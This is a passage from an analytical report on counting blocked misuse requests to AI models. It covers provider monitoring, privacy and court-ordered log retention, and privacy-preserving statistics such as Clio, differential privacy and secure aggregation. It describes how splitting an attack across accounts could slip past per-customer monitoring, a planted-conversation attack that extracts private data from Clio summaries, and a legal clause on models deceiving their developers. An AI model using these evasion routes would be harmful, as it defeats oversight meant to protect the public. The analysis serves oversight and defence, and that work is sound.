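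Neither company has given a false-positive rate in its announcements. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about handling such errors beyond offering an appeal. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags is useful for clearing false positives, and its design leaves that review to the customer. The rates matter to anyone using the totals, because comparing raw counts would be close to meaningless if 70% of flags were wrong at one company and 20% at the other.

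The location of the analysis is also only partly public. Stored text is encrypted, and the software that looks for patterns presumably has to decrypt it first. For Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, that happens in the cloud provider's environment. OpenAI says that its personnel don't have the customer's keys, and Convective adds that once customer-managed keys are on, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. Neither statement establishes whose machines hold the readable text during a scan. According to Metz, OpenAI is separately testing a system that would hide prompts from the company even while its models process them.

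Anthropic lets customers control access policies and audit logging for the stored data, so a bank should be able to check its own logs to see how often the monitoring software opens its records. The logs would show that a scan took place, but not whether it was any good.

Splitting the text among customers may also make it harder to detect an attack spread across several accounts. Under the June rule, Anthropic held the text from everyone who bought directly from it, and could in principle have compared requests from different companies' accounts. Suppose a thief has keys from ten companies and sends one step of an attack through each. The steps end up in ten separate storage accounts, each with its own set of keys. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but they don't explain whether their software can compare text held by different customers. If it can't,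 the monitoring for each customer would examine one innocuous request and raise no flag.

Neither company has pointed to an independent test of how much misuse its system catches. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* calls EFS "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use" but gives no figure to support the claim. Gogia considers the approach entirely feasible, because security teams have worked from indirect indicators for a generation, but expects verification to be the hard part.

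A test would be fairly simple to design. A trusted outside team could use ordinary customer accounts to run 50 simulated attacks, each spread over several sessions, and count how many produced an alert. It could vary the gap between steps from an hour to six weeks to find out how long the monitoring window is, which Anthropic had not disclosed when it announced EFS. Mixing in legitimate security work would also give a false-positive rate. Because the team would have written every session, it would know which ones should produce an alert, and nobody would need to read a real customer's prompts.

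## Privacy law, court orders and duties to keep logs

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose a 30-day storage period, but the law restricts a provider's choice. European privacy law limits how long a provider can hold information about people, while a court can order it to hold the same information for longer. In 2025, for example, a US judge stopped OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT conversations.

### What the GDPR lets a provider keep

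The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that offer services to people in Europe, wherever those companies are based. A company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation).

The regulation sets no number of days, so Anthropic has to justify keeping ordinary Fable prompts for 30 days, and flagged ones for up to two years, by what it uses them for. Counting blocked requests would hardly justify keeping the prompts, since a count doesn't need them. Anthropic has a better case for keeping flagged text to investigate attacks, or a small sample to measure how often its classifiers are wrong.

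The GDPR also allows longer storage for statistical purposes if the company protects the people concerned, for example by replacing their names with codes. A provider could use this rule to keep event records for several years and compare demand rates across those years.

### Whether a count of blocks is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a provider publishes that it blocked 1,240 requests for malware in October (an invented figure), the regulation doesn't cover that total, because nobody can trace it back to any of the people who typed the requests. If one of them later had his account erased, the provider would not have to change the figure.

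An entry in the records behind the total is personal data for the provider if it links a block to a person's account number, because the provider can look up the account. An entry that names only a company usually isn't, since the GDPR protects people and not firms, though a law firm with one lawyer would be an exception. Very small totals can also identify someone. If the provider reports one blocked request about nerve agents from a university department with three members, colleagues may be able to guess who made it.

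An industry body might receive coded event records from providers and add them up. In September 2025, the EU's highest court held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key without being personal for every recipient. If the body had no reasonable means of linking the codes to people, it might have no GDPR duties for those records, but the provider would still have those duties.

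Producing a monthly total also involves personal data, because a classifier has to read each prompt first. The provider needs a lawful basis for that step, but it already needs one to run the filter. Under the GDPR, the provider has good reasons to limit what it stores about individual users but few reasons to withhold the total.

### The order to stop deleting ChatGPT logs

The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users who haven't paid for them. To prove the second claim, they wanted records of what ChatGPT had written.

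In January 2025, Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

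OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and stored requests to its programming interface (API) within 30 days. In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) argued that it already held tens of billions of conversations, far more than anyone could read, and that both sides agreed they needed to work from a sample. It said that full compliance would take months of engineering work. It also claimed that the newspapers had implicitly admitted that at least 99.994% of the data had no bearing on their claims.

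The order did not affect all customers equally. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists who was covered:

| Covered by the order | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| API customers on ordinary terms | API customers with zero data retention (ZDR) |

Wang confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was excluded. ZDR customers were also unaffected, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. If two law firms had sent similar documents through the API on the same day in June, and only one had ZDR, the other firm's prompts would have gone into a legal archive for an unknown period because of a lawsuit it had no part in.

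ZDR was already a selling point before the order, and OpenAI's objection lists it among the security features it advertises to businesses. The objection also says that legal research services rely on OpenAI's retention policies in dealing with their own customers. The order showed those customers that a supplier can be forced to break a promise to delete text after 30 days. A promise never to store the text is much harder for a court to undo, because a duty to preserve evidence ordinarily applies to what a company has.

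### The theory that infringers delete their chats

The newspapers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete the conversation. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had no evidence for this, and that the argument made no sense for the API, where customers can't pick out individual logs to delete. Wang kept the API under the order anyway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that on 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also declined to lift the order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright.

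An analyst counting demands faces the same uncertainty about people who avoid leaving records. Wang asked for a way to test whether the logs that users had marked for deletion differed materially from the rest, and at the May hearing she endorsed a sampling method that OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI could make the same comparison for demands by running one classifier over 100,000 deleted chats and 100,000 retained ones to see whether the deleted chats contained more harmful requests. The October order that ended the duty contains no result from any such comparison.

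OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and allowed their use only for meeting legal obligations. For several months, it held an unusually complete record of ChatGPT use that its misuse investigators could not search.

The two sides agreed to end the continuing duty as of 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) made two exceptions:

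- OpenAI must keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
- It must continue to preserve logs from accounts associated with a list of website domains that the newspapers had identified, wherever the requests come from.

The remaining archive therefore has a large geographic gap. Permission to count refusals in it would be hard to get, and a researcher who got it would learn nothing about Europeans.

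### Twenty million chats

The newspapers wanted to read the logs as well as have them kept. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million logs in July 2025, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed.

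In October OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Both judges thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the evidence gave users enough privacy. They also held that conversations with no copied articles could be relevant, because OpenAI might use them to argue that its copying was fair use.

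National Law Review points out that when one party controls the search tools and matching rules, as OpenAI would under its offer, the other can't check whether the results are complete. The public has the same problem when a developer publishes its own count of blocked requests. The newspapers had a judge who could compel better disclosure, but that meant giving their experts access to millions of strangers' conversations.

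OpenAI says it has complied, after removing or masking private information and restricting how the plaintiffs can copy the data. It also says that the Times and Wang both cited Anthropic's willingness, in another lawsuit, to produce five million of its users' conversations. One developer's concession on stored prompts can therefore be used against its competitors.

The demands grew again in March 2026, when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it had a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). She left her detailed reasons for a later opinion. The logs would presumably show how often ChatGPT repeated articles without the filter.

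### A filter's own records as evidence

*OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) summarises the plaintiffs' account of an OpenAI engineer's testimony in April. He reportedly said that OpenAI introduced a "Bloom" filter soon after the Times sued, as part of a set of tools called Project Giraffe, and that the filter detected and logged repeated text. A Bloom filter is a compact way of checking whether a piece of text matches a stored collection. This one is a safeguard, and each copied passage it catches is a demand on it. OpenAI also allegedly had about 78 million anonymised chats that it had used internally before the lawsuit to study infringement.

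In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court, in *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (News Plaintiffs, 2026), to sanction OpenAI by finding that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying and barring it from arguing otherwise. They also want the jury to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material. OpenAI's own account of the case, which runs to the end of October, lists no ruling on the motion.

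If the allegation about the filter is right, OpenAI had something close to a demand count for copyright, and its opponents now want to use it in court. Removing the prompts from a demand record protects users, but the number can still embarrass the developer. A rising total of blocked suicide requests could help a bereaved family argue that the company knew of a danger. Company lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody keeps the total, even when privacy law would allow it. But a developer with no records can't easily show that its safeguards worked.

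Reviewing stored text to correct a count exposes a company to further legal risk. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The claim is unproven and concerns human review in general, but reading flagged prompts to weed out false alarms could draw the same complaint.

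### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep records that they might otherwise avoid keeping. Under Article 12, "high-risk" AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. A model that an insurer uses to assess risk and set prices for individual life or health policies is high-risk, but the same model generally isn't if the insurer uses it to draft claims letters.

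The records must help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and must support monitoring after it goes on sale. The article sets detailed requirements for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, but doesn't list which events other systems must log. The insurer could reasonably log each block by a safety filter, but the article doesn't clearly require this. It also doesn't require the log to contain every prompt in full.

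The companies that supply and use a high-risk system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Such an event log would be kept longer than the 30 days in the developers' own rules. It would also exist under zero data retention (ZDR), because the insurer would hold it even if OpenAI stored nothing.

None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. They will apply to uses such as insurance pricing and recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already subject to EU safety law from 2 August 2028. Authorities will then be able to request a system's logs, but the Act does not require companies to report how many requests they block. A general chatbot that refuses to write ransomware will mostly fall outside these rules.

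### Monitoring under the EU code of practice

Other parts of the Act apply to the models themselves. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must assess and reduce that risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for these models that describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the legal duties apply to developers whether or not they sign.

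The code's chapter on safety and security calls for signatories to monitor their models after release. Its suggested methods include privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata, which would fit an event record without the prompt, and collecting information about breaches of the developer's usage rules. A monthly count of blocked cyberattack requests would be a sensible way to collect information about breaches, but signatories can choose other methods, and the code has no common definition of a block.

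These duties also apply to open-weight models that pose systemic risk. The code allows for the different ways developers have to learn about these models, and some of the methods it suggests don't require access to anyone's prompts. A developer can watch public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use its model, or provide a form for reporting incidents. These methods can't find refusals on home computers, and the code doesn't require the computers' owners to report them.

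### Incident laws and blocked requests

The laws that require AI companies to report incidents rarely apply when a safeguard works.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Does a successful block count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, meaning events that led to harms such as death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No |
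| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as injuries after the theft of a model or after its developer loses control of it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Ordinarily no |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A similar class of safety incidents | 72 hours | Ordinarily no |
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | Apparent abuse material that a provider knows about | As soon as reasonably possible | Yes |

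California's clause on models that deceive their developers is a possible exception. It depends on what the model did, so a developer might have to report an attempt even if its monitoring caught the model in time. That would be a demand that a safeguard met, but an extremely rare one, and very different from a refusal to write a phishing email.

The federal law on child abuse material shows that legislators can require reports of successful blocks. A provider that detects an abusive image at upload must report it even if the filter stopped the model from processing it. But the law does not require providers to search for such images, so the number of reports depends partly on how hard each company looks.

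From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incident reports it receives. This is the closest thing in these laws to an official AI safety statistic. It will cover critical incidents, so it could show zero for a year in which safeguards stopped every attack.

### What a regulator could ask for today

The European Commission can already require developers of general-purpose models to supply the information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that refuse. It could plausibly ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how many cyberattack requests their filters blocked last quarter, if it stated that it needed the figures to help assess whether the companies are controlling systemic risk. A request for a yearly statistic unrelated to compliance would be harder to justify.

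Such a request would be most useful for records that already exist. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer start labelling its models' own refusals. The Commission's power is also directed at the company that provides the model, so Anthropic might answer that only AWS knows how many Claude requests were blocked on Bedrock.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, how they measure and monitor the harms of companion chatbots. It could send a similar order about blocked requests and publish the combined results. The FTC ordinarily needs clearance from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more companies, which is one reason such studies tend to involve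 fewer. A study of nine companies would cover most of the large American developers but few of the companies that host open models.

A one-off count from the largest developers is therefore possible under existing law on both sides of the Atlantic. A regular count would probably need a new statute, unless the companies agreed to it. The statute would have to define what counts as a demand, set a unit of exposure, and require cloud platforms to report what developers can't see. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial model. It requires online services to publish how often they restrict users' content on their own initiative, along with indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. But lawmakers wrote it for posts and listings, and it is a poor fit for private prompts that a filter blocks before anyone else sees them.

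A new law would also have to deal with the fear of lawsuits. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems both help companies learn and hold them accountable, because people report less freely when they expect a fine. They regard the Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. NASA runs it for the US aviation regulator. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. An AI equivalent could collect counts of demands on similar terms. But to persuade OpenAI's lawyers, the protection would also have to cover the copy of the count that the company keeps.

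## Statistics drawn from prompts that no one reads

A customer that won't let a supplier's staff read its prompts may still let software read them if the software reports only totals. Several companies have built systems that work this way. Anthropic uses one to study what people do with Claude, and Google uses another to learn what people record on their phones. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also keep text from the developer, but they look for individual cases of misuse rather than produce statistics. None of the statistical systems appears to have produced a published count of blocked requests.

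### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

Anthropic introduced its system, Clio, in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it finds patterns across millions of conversations. Suppose 3,000 people ask Claude for phishing emails in one week (an invented figure). Clio would process their conversations in four steps:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. One answer might be that the user asked for an email impersonating a bank and the assistant refused.
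2. A second program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into clusters.
3. A larger Claude model looks at 50 answers from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

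The analyst sees each cluster's title, description and size, and can colour the clusters by the share of conversations in which Claude refused. A model that rereads a conversation can recognise a refusal from the text, so any provider that stores prompts for even a few weeks could count the trained refusals that its filters did not flag.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run of 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

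### Clio's privacy thresholds

After the instructions to omit private details, Clio applies two more protections. It discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations, using an automated auditor to grade the text at each stage. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the first summaries, and none of the final descriptions.

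Clio's minimum cluster sizes make it poorly suited to measuring rare misuse. Suppose people seek help with a biological weapon in 40 of every million conversations (another invented figure). A sample of 250,000 would contain about ten such conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of Clio's weaknesses, uses fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cluster small enough to drop. With that threshold, the ten would disappear from the results or end up in a larger cluster about something else.

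Anthropic doesn't publish its exact cluster settings, because they would help an attacker work out how large a coordinated campaign could grow before Clio showed it as a separate cluster. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means an outsider who finds no cluster for some kind of misuse can't tell how much of that misuse could have gone unreported.

### What the accuracy figures measure

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations covering 18 categories of harmful subjects, its accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlapping categories.

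Both figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations among topics. A count of rare misuse depends more on how often harmless conversations are put under a harmful heading. If that happened to 0.1% of harmless conversations (an invented rate), a sample of 250,000 would produce about 250 false cases alongside the ten real ones. An overall accuracy of 94%, or even 99%, doesn't rule out that error rate.

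### Checking the safety classifiers

Anthropic also uses Clio to investigate misuse. For this work it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that were all asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them.

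A second use, checking safety classifiers, bears more directly on demand counts. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across clusters, the ratings and flags had a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV and discussions of how much damage a Dungeons & Dragons monster could do. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence.

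A provider could publish a comparison of this kind next to its demand count. If it reported 10,000 flags and found that 1,500 of them fell in clusters about job applications (both figures invented), readers would know roughly how far to discount the total. But the comparison depends on Claude's ratings being correct. They agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but the comparison would not reveal a kind of misuse that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

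Clio's coverage is also limited. It can analyse only conversations that have a transcript, and the 2024 results came only from people on the Free and Pro plans. For safety investigations, Anthropic also ran Clio on some traffic from its programming interface, but left out trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements.

### Outside researchers and the 2026 data

Academics and Anthropic's own staff have since used Clio to study education, economic activity and health. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received only aggregated results, which Anthropic then released to the public. By then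 Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

Some of the clusters described people breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic shared most of these but withheld or edited those that showed how users had got around its safeguards, along with some that raised other concerns. In each study, between 1.8% and 3.33% of the clusters were withheld or edited. The public data therefore contains evidence of attempted misuse but omits much of the detail about how safeguards failed, understandably, since it would help future attackers.

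Anthropic warns readers not to treat the clusters as measurements of how common a harm is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives several reasons:

- The instructions to Claude slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a cluster's title can sound worse than its typical conversation.
- Two runs on the same data produce different clusters.
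- Roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster.
- The published accuracy figures cover topics. Nobody validated Clio's judgements of how Claude behaved or how users felt in the same way.

Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how often something happens. Claude could answer one question about every conversation, such as whether the assistant refused to help with a cyberattack, and Clio would add up the answers. The total would effectively be a demand count. The question would need a "not applicable" option, because Claude tends to find a problem in every conversation if the question assumes there is one.

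Fixed categories make it easier to recover numbers that the minimum sizes are supposed to hide. In Anthropic's example, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium. Clio suppresses the last category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

### The attack on a copy of Clio

Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. This would protect users better but also hide more rare misuse.

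Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using artificial medical chats as targets. They planted conversations designed to make Clio's summaries reveal what a particular person had told the chatbot. When the attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attack recovered the person's illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer.

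Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical. An attacker would have to plant the conversations without knowing when researchers would take the sample or what question they would study, and the random sample would have to include those conversations from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They think the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker. Kairouz works at Google and helped develop its competing approach, which offers mathematical guarantees, but whether the criticism is right depends on the experiment.

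The attack depends on sentences that Claude writes about a cluster. An attacker could do far less with a bare monthly total, so the risk is a better argument against publishing detailed descriptions of misuse than against publishing the number of blocks. But planted conversations could still distort that number. Somebody who wanted a developer to look heavily targeted could send it thousands of harmful requests, and each refusal would be a genuine demand on its safeguards.

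### Trusted execution environments

With Clio, the main barrier between Anthropic's employees and the transcripts is company policy, backed by access controls that Anthropic runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) builds part of that barrier into the computer chip. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes it as a protected slice of the processor and memory, isolated from the rest of the machine. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it only inside the protected area, where even someone who controls the machine's operating system can't read it.

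The user also needs to know which program is running inside, since a sealed machine could run software that copies every prompt to its owner. The chip produces a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a process called attestation. If the company has published its code, an outsider can compare this fingerprint with one computed from that code. An auditor could then confirm, without reading any prompts, that a provider counted demands with the program it said it used. This would not show that the program's classifier worked well, or that the provider had sent all its traffic through the program.

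The seal isn't perfect. Researchers regularly find side channels, which are ways to infer what a chip is processing from indirect signs such as timing. Gascón and Raykova expect them to find more.

### What may leave Apple's servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Apple's staff can't access the personal data in a request, and the servers keep none of it after answering. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* states that the system must have no privileged interface that would let its engineers bypass the protections, even when repairing a fault.

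Engineers still need to know whether the servers work, so Apple lets some information out. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple's explanation that the servers, which it calls nodes, have no general-purpose logging mechanism and that "only pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics can leave the node". On an ordinary server, a programmer looking for a fault can have the machine log whatever it is processing, including a user's prompt. On Apple's servers, a program filters the logs before they leave. Apple has released that program's source code, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

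If Apple defined a demand record, it could pass through such a filter. The record might contain the date, the model version, a category of harm and the word "blocked". Apple would have to choose these fields in advance because, as under zero data retention, it would have no prompts to count again later.

Google and Meta have comparable systems. Google describes its Private AI Compute as a group of machines that run only attested software, encrypt the traffic among themselves and keep administrators out of the running programs. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have AI summarise their messages without Meta reading them. It is unclear whether Apple, Google or Meta runs a classifier for misuse inside these systems, and none of them appears to have published a total of blocked requests. Google has shown in another product that a company can run such a classifier and publish totals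 even when the hardware is sealed.

### Google's provably private insights

Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes speech. Google wanted to know what people use the app for, such as reminders or business meetings, without collecting readable transcripts. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains the method. It builds on confidential federated analytics, a technique announced seven months earlier in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025).

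If users have agreed to help improve the app, their phones encrypt some transcripts and upload them with a list of the processing steps that the server may apply. A key service, also running in a TEE, releases the decryption key only to software on that list. A Gemma model, one of Google's open-weight models, then classifies each transcript by topic inside the TEE. The system counts the transcripts on each topic, adds random noise to the totals and releases only the noisy totals to Google.

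Google could give the model a different question, such as whether a request seeks help with malware, and the output would be a count of misuse. The privacy guarantee comes from the noise, so it would hold for any question. If several developers ran the same published program on their own traffic, outsiders could verify that they had all applied the same definition of a demand. The systems compared in earlier sections don't allow this check.

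The present version would struggle with the traffic of a large chatbot. In a June talk, Tandon (2026), also of Google, reported that it ran only on ordinary processors, used a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and handled up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. Models above 20 billion parameters were a significant challenge, so even the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight safety classifiers is at about the limit. Google hopes to move the work to faster chips.

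### Noise and rare categories

The random noise in Google's system provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a published statistic can reveal about any one person or account. Without noise, a change in an exact total can reveal what one person did. Suppose a provider reports 41 blocked requests about nerve agents, then corrects the figure to 40 after removing one customer's data. Anyone who knows whose data was removed can tell that this customer triggered the filter once. If the provider had added a small random number to each figure, a difference of one would reveal little about the customer.

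The strength of the protection depends on a parameter, ε (epsilon). If two sets of records differ only in one account's data, then under differential privacy no published result can be more than e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. At ε = 1, the setting Lagzdin and Ramage report for Recorder, that factor is about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

The noise added to a count usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one account can change the count. With ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 if each account can add at most one demand, and about 28 if each can add up to 20.

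| Most demands one account can add (Δ) | Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 | Compared with a true count of 40 | Compared with a true count of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.5% | 0.004% |
| 20 | 28 | 71% | 0.07% |

Suppose the 40,000 are blocked requests for malware and the 40 are blocked requests for help with a biological weapon. With a limit of 20 per account, the noise makes no practical difference to the malware figure. The published figure for biological weapons would fall between −20 and 100 in 95% of months, and would be zero or less in about 7%. If the true number doubled to 80 the next month, the noise in the difference between the two figures would have a standard deviation of 40, so an analyst could not distinguish the doubling from chance. Differential privacy distorts small counts the most in proportion to their size, and the smallest counts are likely to be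 in the categories where a single success could kill thousands of people.

A provider can reduce the noise by counting each account once per month, however many times the filter blocks it. This count is arguably more informative when one attacker sends 300 versions of the same prompt. But if a company's employees share one account, 50 of them could trigger the filter and add only one to the total. The limit of 20 also undercounts people who share an account, though by less.

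Publishing less often also helps. If the provider allowed each account 20 demands per year and published one annual figure, a true total of 480 would have noise of about 6%, but regulators would wait up to a year to learn of a surge. The provider could instead publish the noisy figure and give the exact one to a regulator in confidence. Data protection law generally does not restrict large totals, so a provider could also publish exact figures for the common categories and add noise only to small ones.

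Researchers have tried to give Clio-like summaries the same guarantee. Clio itself lacks it, and the attack by Annamalai and colleagues exploits this weakness. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) proposed a method that adds noise when it groups conversations and picks out keywords. A model then writes descriptions from this protected material, never from the conversations themselves. The method also loses information about rare topics, because it has to hide keywords that only a few people used.

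### Adding up figures that companies keep secret

Even a developer with a reliable total may not want competitors or opposing lawyers to see it. Secure aggregation lets several parties compute a sum without revealing what each contributed. In a simple version, every pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. With three companies and invented figures, it works like this:

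| Company | True count | Secret numbers | Figure it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | +700, +450 | 2,350 |
| B | 300 | −700, +90 | −310 |
| C | 500 | −450, −90 | −40 |
| Total | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so an industry body that receives the last column learns the correct total but nothing useful about A, B or C. Real protocols use much larger random numbers. At least three companies have to take part, because with two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. If A and B shared their figures, they could work out C's in the same way.

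Secure aggregation also reduces the noise needed for differential privacy. Suppose ten developers each blocked 40 requests about biological weapons and counted at most 20 from any one account. If each published its own noisy figure, the noise in their sum would have a standard deviation of about 89, against a true total of 400. If they combined their exact figures first and added noise once, the standard deviation would be about 28, assuming that no customer had accounts with several of them. For rare and severe misuse, an industry-wide total could therefore be usable even when no single company's figure was.

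Keeping each company's count secret also hides mistakes in it. Nobody could tell from the total if C entered zero every month or counted only requests that a person had confirmed, or if Anthropic and AWS both entered the same block on Bedrock. The companies would have to agree on definitions beforehand and let an auditor check how each one counts, perhaps through attested software.

Google has used secure aggregation to combine data from large numbers of phones. Older protocols needed the phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova describe a new one in which each phone sends a single encrypted message. The server can add the messages together while they are still encrypted, and small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the sum. A dozen AI companies could easily keep their servers online through several rounds, so agreeing to use the method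 would be a bigger obstacle for them than the technology.

### Which methods are in use

| Method | Status | Use for counting demands |
|---|---|---|
| Clio | In use at Anthropic since 2024; outside studies in 2026 | Finds misuse and checks classifiers; no published total |
| Private Cloud Compute | In use at Apple | No published total |
| Provably private insights | In use in Google's Recorder app | None known; it counts topics of recordings |
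| Differentially private chatbot summaries | Research proposal | None known |
| Secure aggregation across phones | In use at Google | Planned for Android's safety classifiers |
| Secure aggregation among AI developers | No known use | None |

The planned use on Android is the most similar to a demand count. SafetyCore, a Google service on Android phones, supports features that use classifiers to detect unwanted content on the phone itself. Google plans to use the new protocol to learn how well those classifiers perform across many phones, including how often they are right, without seeing what triggered them. SafetyCore protects people from content rather than guarding a chatbot against misuse, but it shows that a company can gather statistics about a safeguard that runs entirely on someone else's device.

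### Models that send nothing out

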